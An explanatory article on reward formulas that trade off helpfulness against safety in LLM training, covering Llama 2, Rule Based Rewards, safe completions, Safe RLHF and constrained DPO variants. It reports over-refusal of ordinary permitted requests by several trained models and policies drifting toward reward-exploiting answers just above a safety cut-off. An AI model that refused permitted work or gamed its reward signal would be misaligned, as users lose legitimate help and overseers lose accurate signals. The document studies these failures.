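Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because it suspected that conflict between these goals would make it harder for a single model to judge both. Annotators followed different guidelines for each. For the safety data, they also marked whether each answer was safe. Meta excluded comparisons in which annotators had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one, so the data gave safety priority before any formula combined the two scores.

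Meta trained the safety and helpfulness models partly on each other's type of data, so they were not fully separate. It mixed 10% helpfulness comparisons into the safety model's data because this made the model more accurate when both answers were safe. On Meta's safety test, the safety model agreed with annotators 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The gap was wider on the helpfulness test, where the safety model agreed 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%.

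The switch itself looks like this:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta then rescaled the result to keep training stable and to balance it against the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers that fell below the cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of unsafe answers. The other 45% would have earned their full helpfulness score on an untagged prompt, so the formula relied heavily on tagging the right prompts. The reward also jumps at the cut-off. On an untagged prompt, a perfectly helpful answer earns 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but 1.0 if its safety score is 0.15. This gives the policy a strong incentive to produce answers that score just above the cut-off, where small errors in the safety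 model matter most.

On tagged prompts, the danger is over-refusal, because a refusal beats a careful partial answer whenever the safety model scores it even slightly higher. Only the helpfulness data used to train the safety model counteracts this.

### Rule Based Rewards

In 2024, OpenAI researchers published a sum with many small parts. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. To this they added points for specific features of the answer, such as whether it contains a short apology, refuses, complies or criticises the user. Each feature is a yes-or-no statement, and a language model acting as grader estimates the probability that it is true:

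$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpfulness}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here each $\phi_i$ is a feature, usually the grader's probability that one statement is true, and $w_i$ is the number of points that statement is worth. A few features combine several statements into a class such as "ideal" or "disallowed". The formula used 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the right response was to comply, refuse briefly or decline with sympathy.

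Nobody has to guess the points. The developers write rules that rank kinds of answer. On a request the model should refuse, for example, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above compliance. The researchers generated four answers of different quality for each of about 6,700 prompts and fitted the points so that the total reward reproduced the ranking. For each pair, the loss is

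$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}})$$

If the better answer leads by 0.3 points, the loss is 0.7, and it falls to zero once the lead reaches a full point. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. In the lock-picking case, developers who wanted the partial answer would rank it first, and the fitting would search for points that put it ahead. People therefore set the trade-off when they write the ranking, and the fitting only converts it into numbers.

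The researchers compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. Team members who knew the safety rules well judged the answers without knowing which version wrote them.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | **97.1** |

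F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, an average that drops sharply when either one is low. The model trained with Rule Based Rewards scored highest, at 97.1 against 91.7 for the model trained on human safety data, because it rarely refused safe requests. But F1 is also a fixed formula that sets how much safety counts, and it ranked the helpfulness-only model, which had no safety training, above the human-data model. On a separate set of unsafe requests from real users, the helpfulness-only model avoided disallowed content 69% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the human-data model and 96% for Rule Based Rewards. A developer worried mainly about such requests might reasonably choose the human-data model and accept its refusals of safe ones.

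At first, that version refused every safe request in the researchers' test set, even though safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data. This happened because only a third of the safe prompts came with a refusal that annotators had ranked low, so the reward model gave refusals nearly the same score as helpful answers. The researchers added the missing refusals by hand and retrained, and the 91.7 comes from the retrained version. With Rule Based Rewards, the formula penalises an unnecessary refusal directly as soon as the policy produces one.

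The researchers also tried setting the points by hand, from +1 for an ideal answer to −1 for disallowed content. This generally led to more unnecessary refusals than fitting the points did. Multiplying the hand-set points by ten made the policy about as safe as the human-data version, with many fewer unnecessary refusals.

Even with the formula held constant, Mu and colleagues changed the trade-off between safety and over-refusal by varying the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer. Grader quality also mattered. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest 44%, and policies trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests.

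### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a method that Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion training, in which the reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. One reward model scores how well an answer complies with OpenAI's written safety policy, from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for minor or borderline violations. Another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe answer therefore gets a reward of zero, however useful it is.

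The definition of helpfulness matters as much as the multiplication, because the developer can use it to change which answer wins without changing the formula. An answer can score well by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives. In the lock-picking table, a bare refusal had a helpfulness of 0.2. If the grader gave 0.55 to a refusal that included a locksmith's number and good advice, that refusal's reward would also be 0.55, higher than the partial answer's 0.51.

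OpenAI also rewrote part of its safety policy. The old rules on illegal activity were based mainly on whether the user was asking for advice on wrongdoing. The new ones are based on whether the answer would make the wrongdoing materially easier, so the model can give a general overview of how car thieves work but not a usable procedure. If the user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should still refuse to give information that would otherwise be acceptable.

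To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture and amount of safety training. One learned to either comply or refuse, and the other learned safe completion. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, which differ in many ways besides their safety training. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. A reasoning model graded the answers.

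On dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's, and its safe answers were more helpful. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training also improved safety on dual-use requests, with a small but significant gain in helpfulness. On openly malicious requests, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 10 percentage points, while the two models in the controlled pair were about equally safe overall. The safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor.

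In the controlled pair, helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. Part of this increase comes from how refusals are graded. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety advice scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives can score 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two by refusing more constructively, which is an improvement even though it doesn't give users more of what they wanted.

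Outside reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity:

| Comparison | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |

Failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

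These results are good evidence that safe-completion training works better than training a model to either comply or refuse. They are much weaker evidence that multiplying the two scores works better than adding them, because the models in the controlled comparison were trained on different example answers as well as different rewards, and neither was trained on a weighted sum of the same two scores. The gains might come mostly from teaching the model that it can give a partial answer.

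Independent testing suggests that partial answers are hard to get right. *OpenSafeIntent* also multiplies scores to evaluate models, but its safety score is either 0 or 1, so a borderline answer gets full credit or none. GPT-5.4 scored highest of 20 models, averaging 0.56, though a perfect 1 isn't realistic because a third of the prompts are malicious. On dual-use prompts, the judge rated 58% of high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. Answers that left out the procedure often still revealed a useful weak point or strategy. The judge rated only 19% of answers unsafe when they turned the request into a safer task and helped with that in detail. In the lock-picking case, this favours explaining how to reach a locksmith over explaining how locks fail.

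### Formulas in more recent training

Newer accounts do not agree on one formula. Some developers still train a single reward model and try to fix problems in its training data. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's rejected examples were unsafe answers to harmful prompts and unnecessary refusals of safe ones. This addresses the kind of data gap that made OpenAI's human-data model refuse everything, but the trade-off still depends on the data.

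The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows why safety can't be the only score. Alibaba's Qwen team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on harmful requests with a reward based only on safety. This training raised the model's refusal rate on test prompts from 13% to 97% with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The team then tried a reward based on a helpfulness score, capped at −10 for unsafe answers and −5 for refusals. The model trained with this reward refused only 5% of the test prompts, although about nine in ten were harmful, because it had learned to respond to harmful requests in other ways.

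One judge rated 98% of those responses safe, while another rated only 86.5% safe. The same judges differed by just 0.3 points on the model that nearly always refused. Refusals are easy to grade, so the more a formula encourages partial answers, the more its results depend on what the safety grader counts as safe.

Other designs sort prompts by type and apply a different rule to each. In *Self-ReSET* (2026), a safe answer earns 1, unless it refuses a harmless prompt, and everything else earns 0. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) awards 1.5 points for safety on harmful prompts but 0.5 on sensitive ones, where complying earns another 1.0. If those points are simply added, an unsafe answer that complies with a sensitive prompt earns 1.0 and a safe refusal earns only 0.5, which the developer may not have intended.

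Reflection, a company that releases open models, describes a pass-or-fail version in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The model passes on a harmful request if it refuses or steers towards something safer, and on a harmless request only if it answers. The request's label determines what counts as right, so no single answer involves a trade-off. The lock-picking request would need a label before training, and the partial answer could pass under one label and fail under the other. OpenAI's product of scores was meant to avoid this dependence on labels.

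The balance across requests then depends heavily on the mix of prompts. Reflection used five harmful prompts for every harmless one, so a policy that refused everything would pass on five out of six. During reinforcement learning, the model's refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to its earlier level, while its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later stage merged this model with one trained for general ability. Although changing this balance was not its main purpose, the merge reversed much of the shift, lowering refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raising compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. The released model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

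## How does training under a harm limit work?

Under a harm limit, the developer decides how much harm is acceptable on average, and training adjusts the weight given to safety until the model stays within that limit. With a fixed formula, the developer sets the weight in advance and finds out only after training how much harm the model still does. Changing the harm limit later means retraining the policy, but the developer can reuse the labels and scoring models.

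Dai and colleagues at Peking University applied this approach to language models in 2023 and called it Safe RLHF. They took the idea from safe reinforcement learning, which studies how to maximise a reward while keeping some measure of harm below a limit.

### Separate judgements of help and harm

Safe RLHF's annotators first checked single answers to prompts against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, financial crime, privacy violations and self-harm. They marked an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then saw two answers to the same prompt and ranked them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

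Annotators rank responses for helpfulness without considering how dangerous they are. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a well-organised plan ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Early talks with the annotation team suggested that workers might struggle with this separation, so the researchers wrote one guide to the harm categories and another to the difference between the two rankings.

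Annotators were more consistent when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers also checked a tenth of the work themselves and agreed with at least 90% of the separate judgements, but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. The gain in agreement between annotators is modest, and they still disagreed on about a third of comparisons. But the gain fits the idea that an overall judgement leaves each person to weigh help against harm in their own way.

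The list of categories also affects the trade-off. It includes controversial political topics and adult content as well as terrorism and child abuse, and an answer counts as unsafe if it poses a risk in any category. A developer who removed politics from the list would get a model that discusses politics more freely under the same numerical limit.

### How the cost model gets a meaningful zero

The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model needed more, because a limit of zero means nothing if every score can shift up by five points without consequence. Its loss for each pair of answers therefore has two parts:

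$$L = -\log \sigma\big(C(y_{\text{worse}}) - C(y_{\text{better}})\big) \;-\; \sum_{y} \log \sigma\big(s(y)\,C(y)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the cost, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, and $s(y)$ is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first part is the ordinary ranking loss, except that the more harmful answer should get the higher score, which here is the cost. The sum covers both answers in the pair and is small when unsafe answers have positive costs and safe answers have negative ones.

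To see what the labels add, suppose the cost model gives the lock-picking answers the harm scores from the earlier table, and then someone adds 5 to each.

| Answer | Label | Cost | Label loss | Cost plus 5 | Label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Unsafe | +4 | 0.02 | +9 | 0.00 |
| Partial | Safe | −1 | 0.31 | +4 | 4.02 |
| Refusal | Safe | −3 | 0.05 | +2 | 2.13 |

The ranking loss stays the same because the gaps between the answers haven't changed. The label loss rises from 0.38 to 6.15, so training pushes the scores back down. Dai and colleagues describe each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer exactly on the boundary, with a cost of zero.

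The cost can therefore also be read roughly as a probability. A cost of −3 corresponds to about a 5% chance that annotators would call the answer unsafe, and a cost of −1 to about 27%. This means the cost reflects how sure annotators would be that an answer is unsafe more than how much damage it would do.

To test the design, the researchers trained a version on the rankings alone. Its scores predicted the safety labels correctly only 55.4% of the time, so no cut-off could have separated safe answers from unsafe ones. With the labels included, the model predicted them with 95.62% accuracy on first-round data and also ranked answers more accurately (74.47% compared with 69.5%). Label accuracy fell to about 85% in the second and third rounds.

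Training reduced harm much less when the researchers replaced the ranking-based cost with the score of an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier. A likely reason is that rankings identify the less bad of two unsafe answers, so training can push the policy toward it.

### The limit and the multiplier

With both models in hand, the developer can state the goal:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le b$$

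Here $R$ is the helpfulness score, $C$ the cost and $b$ the harm limit. The researchers first wrote the goal with a limit on the cost of every answer, then replaced it with this limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. They set $b$ to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

Reinforcement learning needs one number to maximise, so the researchers turned the limit into a penalty using a standard technique, the Lagrangian method:

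$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - b\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is a trade-off weight set to minimize the total that the policy is trained to maximize. If average harm is above the limit, raising $\lambda$ lowers the total without bound. If average harm is below the limit, the total is lowest when $\lambda$ is zero, which leaves only helpfulness. The best policy is therefore the most helpful one that stays within the limit.

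In practice, training approaches this by alternating between the policy and the multiplier:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the two models score them for helpfulness and harm.
2. The training program adjusts the policy's parameters to raise $R - \lambda C$, a weighted sum with the current multiplier as its weight.
3. The program updates a running average of the cost, $\bar{C}$, and uses it to change the multiplier.

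The rule for the last step is

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar{C}_k - b)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed. It was 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 afterwards. Because the rule acts on the logarithm, the multiplier can shrink towards zero but never reach it, and it can't start there either. The researchers started it at 1, 0.5 and 1 in the three rounds.

The rule also makes a small multiplier change slowly. Suppose average cost is 2 points above the limit and $\alpha$ is 0.04. A multiplier of 1 rises to 1.083 in one step, while a multiplier of 0.1 rises only to 0.1008. A multiplier that has dropped very low during a safe stretch of training will therefore take a long time to recover when harm returns.

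To keep training steady, the program divides the combined score by $1+\lambda$, so helpfulness and harm share a fixed total influence. At a multiplier of 1 they count equally, and at 3 harm gets three quarters of the influence. The penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the same strength throughout.

### Three answers and a moving multiplier

A simpler rule makes the behaviour easier to follow. Let the multiplier start at 0 and change by 0.1 times the amount by which harm exceeds the limit, without going below zero:

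$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + 0.1\,(C_k - b)\big)$$

Suppose the harm limit is 0 and the policy immediately switches to the answer with the highest combined score, keeping its current answer in a tie. The full answer has a helpfulness of 10 and a harm of +4, so it scores $10 - 4\lambda$. The partial answer scores $6 + \lambda$ and the refusal $1 + 3\lambda$.

| Step | Multiplier | Full | Partial | Refusal | Policy gives | Next multiplier |
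|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | **10.0** | 6.0 | 1.0 | Full | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | **8.4** | 6.4 | 2.2 | Full | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | **6.8** | **6.8** | 3.4 | Full (tie) | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 5.2 | **7.2** | 4.6 | Partial | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 5.6 | **7.1** | 4.3 | Partial | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 | **7.0** | 4.0 | Partial | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 6.4 | **6.9** | 3.7 | Partial | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.8 | **6.8** | **6.8** | 3.4 | Partial (tie) | 0.7 |
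| 9 | 0.7 | **7.2** | 6.7 | 3.1 | Full | 1.1 |

After step 9 the multiplier is back at 1.1, and steps 5 to 9 repeat forever. The full answer exceeds the limit by 4 points, so the multiplier rises quickly. The partial answer is only 1 point under the limit, so the multiplier falls slowly until the full answer scores higher again.

In each cycle the policy gives the partial answer four times and the full answer once. Its average harm is exactly 0 and its average helpfulness is 6.8, the most that any mixture of these answers can achieve within the limit. But the policy gives only one kind of answer at each step, so stopping training at step 8 would produce a model that always gives the partial answer, and stopping at step 9 would produce one that always gives the full answer.

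A real policy changes gradually, which makes the swings smaller, but the result still depends on when training stops. Dai and colleagues compared versions of the model saved at different steps of a run and kept one that seemed well trained without having learned to exploit the scoring models. They chose it using human ratings on a small test set, plus a reward model and a cost model trained on data from all three rounds. So human judgment helped set the final balance, even though the multiplier was adjusted automatically.

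The developer also has to choose a limit the policy can meet. With a limit of −2, the multiplier would climb to about 2.5, where the refusal starts to score higher than the partial answer, and the policy would alternate between the two. With a limit of −4, even constant refusal would violate the limit, so the multiplier would keep rising and helpfulness would count for less and less.

### What three rounds achieved

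The researchers ran the whole procedure three times. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model built on the first version of Meta's LLaMA, and named the results Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. On the evaluation prompts, annotators marked 53.08% of Alpaca's answers as harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's.

Judges also compared the models' answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The table shows Beaver-v3's gains over Alpaca-7B.

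| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| People | +364 | +238 |
| GPT-4 | +245 | +268 |

Based on the human ratings, on the usual Elo scale, Beaver-v3 would win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. By the third round the model was already fairly safe, so training mostly held harm steady and raised helpfulness. A harm limit should have this effect, because training no longer rewards further reductions in harm once the model meets the limit.

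The drop to 2.45% can't be attributed to the limit alone. Before the second and third rounds, members of the team attacked the latest model by hand and added prompts that had exposed its weaknesses. They also collected new labels, retrained both scoring models and tightened the limit from 0 to −3. Their comparison with ordinary RLHF, which is based on single overall preferences, used only answers from the first round. In that comparison, ordinary RLHF clearly improved helpfulness but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did.

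Some attacks led Beaver-v1 to answer a question while saying it couldn't. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, it said it couldn't answer, discussed knives and guns, and then said again that it couldn't answer. The researchers regard such replies as an intermediate stage as the model becomes both more helpful and more harmless. Beaver-v3 refused that question outright, but it also refused to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, which a debating student might reasonably ask about.

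Later evidence casts doubt on the gain in helpfulness. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained their own model with Safe RLHF and had five annotators judge its answers to 100 test questions. Its safety score was 0.93, up from 0.43 for the starting model, but its helpfulness score was 0.50, down from 0.87. They attribute the conflict between human and automated helpfulness ratings to different definitions of helpfulness. Whether Safe RLHF makes a model more helpful therefore seems to depend on how much credit judges give for answering dangerous questions.

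### Against seven fixed trade-off weights

If a multiplier is just a trade-off weight that changes during training, a developer could try a few fixed weights instead. Dai and colleagues tested this by training policies on $R - \nu C$ with $\nu$ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100.

The two lowest weights improved helpfulness at the expense of safety, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the policies trained with them still improved less than the Safe RLHF policy. The researchers conclude that adjusting the weight during training works better than fixing it in advance.

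The experiment supports only the narrower claim that Safe RLHF beat these seven weights on one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. It tested no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, the range where the balance was best. A developer who already had the two scoring models could try more weights in that range.

Another weakness is the judge, GPT-4, which Dai and colleagues used to decide how often each policy beat Alpaca-7B. In their published instructions for judging harmlessness, they told GPT-4 to favour answers that did what the user asked, and to expect more helpful information from answers that were already safe. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 also favours safer answers when it judges helpfulness. If each score partly reflects the other quality, the scores are a poor guide to how much of one quality a policy gave up for the other.

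Safe RLHF is also expensive for its size. Dai and colleagues put its cost at about $70,000 for annotation and $120,000 for training equipment. Each round took roughly three weeks of data collection and 10 to 20 hours of training. The scoring models have to rate newly written answers throughout that training, a step that later methods are designed to remove.

### The same limit without reinforcement learning

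Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It relies on a fact about the usual goal of maximising a reward $r$ minus a drift penalty. The best policy for that goal has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Each answer's probability is its probability under the starting model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

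$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. The policy can therefore serve as its own preference model. An answer's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, and DPO fits those scores to the annotators' choices.

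A harm limit makes this harder. Training under a multiplier $\lambda$ needs comparisons that rank answers by $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost, but annotators ranked helpfulness and harm separately. Three later methods get around this problem.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) introduces **C-DPO**, which keeps the reward and cost models but drops reinforcement learning. It uses the two models to score the answers already in the dataset, then relabels each pair according to $r - \lambda c$. With a multiplier of 0.4, the full lock-picking answer scores 8.4 and the partial one 6.4, so the new label favours the full answer 88% of the time. With a multiplier of 1, the scores are 6 and 7, and the label favours the partial answer 73% of the time. C-DPO then trains a policy on the new labels, measures how far the policy's average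 cost is from the limit, adjusts the multiplier and repeats the process.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with a limit of 0 and compared it with Beaver-v1 on 2,000 prompts.

| Model | Average helpfulness | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | +12.45 |
| C-DPO, multiplier 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| C-DPO, multiplier 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |

C-DPO with a multiplier of 0.4 narrowly met the harm limit and was much more helpful than Beaver-v1. Beaver-v1's harmfulness was far below the limit, so it could apparently have been more helpful and still met it. However, the comparison isn't controlled, because Beaver-v1 started from Alpaca-7B, an older and weaker base model.

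**Primal-dual DPO** also drops the separate reward and cost models. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, first train one policy on the helpfulness comparisons with ordinary DPO. Its scores then stand in for a reward model. They train a second policy on the harm comparisons, using the fact that the best policy for a given multiplier has scores that differ between answers by the same amount as $r - \lambda c$. The harm gap between answers $a$ and $b$ is therefore

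$$c(a) - c(b) = \frac{\big[r(a) - r(b)\big] - \big[r_\lambda(a) - r_\lambda(b)\big]}{\lambda}$$

where $r$ comes from the helpfulness policy and $r_\lambda$ from the policy in training. For the lock-picking answers at a multiplier of 1, the full answer leads the partial one by 4 points on helpfulness and trails it by 1 point in the combined score. The formula gives a harm gap of 5, which matches the original table. Training adjusts the second policy until the harm gaps computed in this way fit the annotators' harm rankings.

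To update the multiplier, Wei and colleagues use a fixed set of answers labelled safe or unsafe. They estimate the policy's average harm by giving more weight to the labelled answers it has become more likely to write. In their experiments, 1,024 labelled examples were enough. They took a policy already trained with a multiplier of 2 and improved its results with less than an hour of extra training, during which the multiplier was updated.

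They also prove that the loss of helpfulness and any breach of the limit shrink as the number of rounds grows, apart from errors that come from limited data. The proof covers a mixture of the policies from all rounds, not just the last one. This matters because, in the lock-picking cycle, the mixture met the limit exactly even though one step in five broke it badly. The proof also treats prompts and answers as entries in a finite table, so it doesn't strictly apply to neural networks.

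**SafeDPO**, by Kim and colleagues, also drops the multiplier and returns to the stricter goal of a limit on every answer. In theory, the best policy for that goal never gives unsafe answers and divides all the probability among the safe ones. Suppose the starting model gives the full answer 50% of the time, the partial answer 30% and the refusal 20%. With $\beta$ at 5, the ideal policy would never give the full answer, and would give the partial answer 80% of the time and the refusal 20%.

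To train towards this, SafeDPO edits the helpfulness comparisons using the safety labels:

- If the more helpful answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the method discards the pair.

In the lock-picking case, the partial answer then ranks above both the full answer and the refusal. The developer trains on the edited data with ordinary DPO and can add a margin that pushes safe and unsafe answers further apart. The developer no longer sets a numerical limit, so the labels alone determine which answers count as unsafe. An answer that annotators considered barely unsafe is treated the same as one they considered severely unsafe.

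| Method | Reward model | Cost model | Reinforcement learning | Multiplier | Limit applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The average |
| C-DPO | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The average |
| Primal-dual DPO | Replaced by a policy | No | No | Yes | The average |
| SafeDPO | No | No | No | No | Every answer |

In Kim and colleagues' human evaluation, SafeDPO scored 0.94 for safety and Safe RLHF scored 0.93, and both scored 0.50 for helpfulness. They differed more clearly on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous. GPT-5.1 judged the XSTest answers.

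| Training | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts | Safe prompts refused, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO without pairs that favour an unsafe answer | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Deleting the bad examples did little, so most of the benefit came from training the policy to prefer the safe answer in those pairs. SafeDPO gave 31 fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF but refused 23 more safe requests. Kim and colleagues expected something like these extra refusals, because a policy that may never give an unsafe answer tends to avoid anything that resembles one.

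Primal-dual DPO may lose less helpfulness than SafeDPO for similar safety. In Wei and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, primal-dual DPO with a multiplier of 3 scored 13.6 for harmlessness and 2.6 for helpfulness, while SafeDPO scored 13.0 and 1.1. Results on Qwen2.5 7B had the same pattern, although the difference in harmlessness was within the margin of error. The multiplier stayed fixed in these runs, so they show that the training objective works well but provide little evidence about whether searching for the multiplier automatically adds anything.

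## Is a harm limit more than a weight found automatically?

When training under a harm limit ends, the multiplier has some final value, say 0.8. A new policy trained on helpfulness minus 0.8 times harm can reach the best possible score and still be the wrong policy. A theorem from 2019 supports much of the view that a limit only saves the developer from trying one trade-off weight after another, but the theorem concerns the best score a policy can reach, not which policies reach it.

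### Why the two look the same

Take the three lock-picking answers again, with helpfulness of 10, 6 and 1 and harm of +4, −1 and −3, and a limit of 0 on average harm. For any trade-off weight $\lambda$, consider the highest total that a policy can reach:

$$d(\lambda) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - b\big)$$

For every trade-off weight $\lambda$, $d(\lambda)$ is a ceiling on how helpful a policy within the limit can be, because the harm term for such a policy is either zero or a bonus. The ceiling is 10 at a weight of 0, 8.4 at 0.4, 6.8 at 0.8 and 7.2 at 1.2. The lowest ceiling, 6.8, is exactly the helpfulness of the best policy within the limit, which mixes 20% full answers with 80% partial ones.

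The difference between the lowest ceiling and the best achievable result is called the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for a broad class of problems in which an agent maximises one reward while keeping others above set levels.

The proof relies on mixing policies. With a harm limit of −1, the best policy always gives the partial answer and scores 6 for helpfulness. With a limit of +4, the best policy always gives the full answer and scores 10. Following the first policy 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time gives an average harm of 0 and an average helpfulness of 6.8. Policies can be mixed this way between any two limits, so the curve of best helpfulness against the harm limit never dips below a straight line between two of its points. The slope at each point of such a curve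 is the matching trade-off weight. Between the partial and full answers, the slope is 4 points of helpfulness for 5 of harm, or 0.8.

Paternain and colleagues conclude that trade-off weights and limits "trace the same Pareto front", so trying every weight would produce the same curve as trying every limit. They add that the relationship between a particular weight and a particular limit isn't simple, and that stating the limit is often much easier.

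### What the proof assumes

The theorem requires bounded scores and at least one policy strictly inside the limit. A developer can usually arrange both. In the lock-picking example, the second condition fails only if the limit is −3 or lower, because then even a policy that always refuses is not strictly inside it.

A harder assumption to meet is that the policy can be any rule that assigns probabilities to answers, including any mixture of two other rules. A neural network of fixed size can't represent every such rule. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the distance between the ideal policy and the nearest one the network can represent. The bound also grows with the multiplier, so a poor fit can cause a larger loss where meeting the limit gives up more reward. They admit that most networks in use at the time were not flexible enough, because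 they produced only the mean, and sometimes the spread, of a distribution over actions. This matters less for language models, which give each possible next word or word fragment its own probability.

Training must also find a nearly optimal policy for every value of the multiplier. Nobody can guarantee this for a neural network, because training can settle on a policy that no small change improves even though a very different one would be better.

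Paternain and colleagues tested both assumptions in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they computed the exact best route for each multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they took only one training step per multiplier, the gap shrank more slowly. When they made the policy treat neighbouring squares alike, the gap grew, and the coarsest policy never learned the task.

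Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, give a small example of what goes wrong without mixing. The task is to choose a number $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ that makes $\cos x$ as small as possible while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit, say 0.5. The answer is about 0.52. If a developer replaces the limit with a penalty and minimises $\cos x + c \sin x$, any $c$ below 1 gives $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit. Any $c$ above 1 gives 0, which keeps $\sin x$ much lower than necessary. When $c$ is exactly 1, the two results tie, so no value of $c$ gives 0.52.

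This doesn't contradict the theorem, because $x$ must be a single number rather than a mixture. But it is a reason not to apply the theorem directly to a network's parameters, which are also single numbers. The multiplier isn't clearly better, either. Ramirez and colleagues note that plain alternating updates also fail on this problem, and reach 0.52 only when the multiplier's movements are damped.

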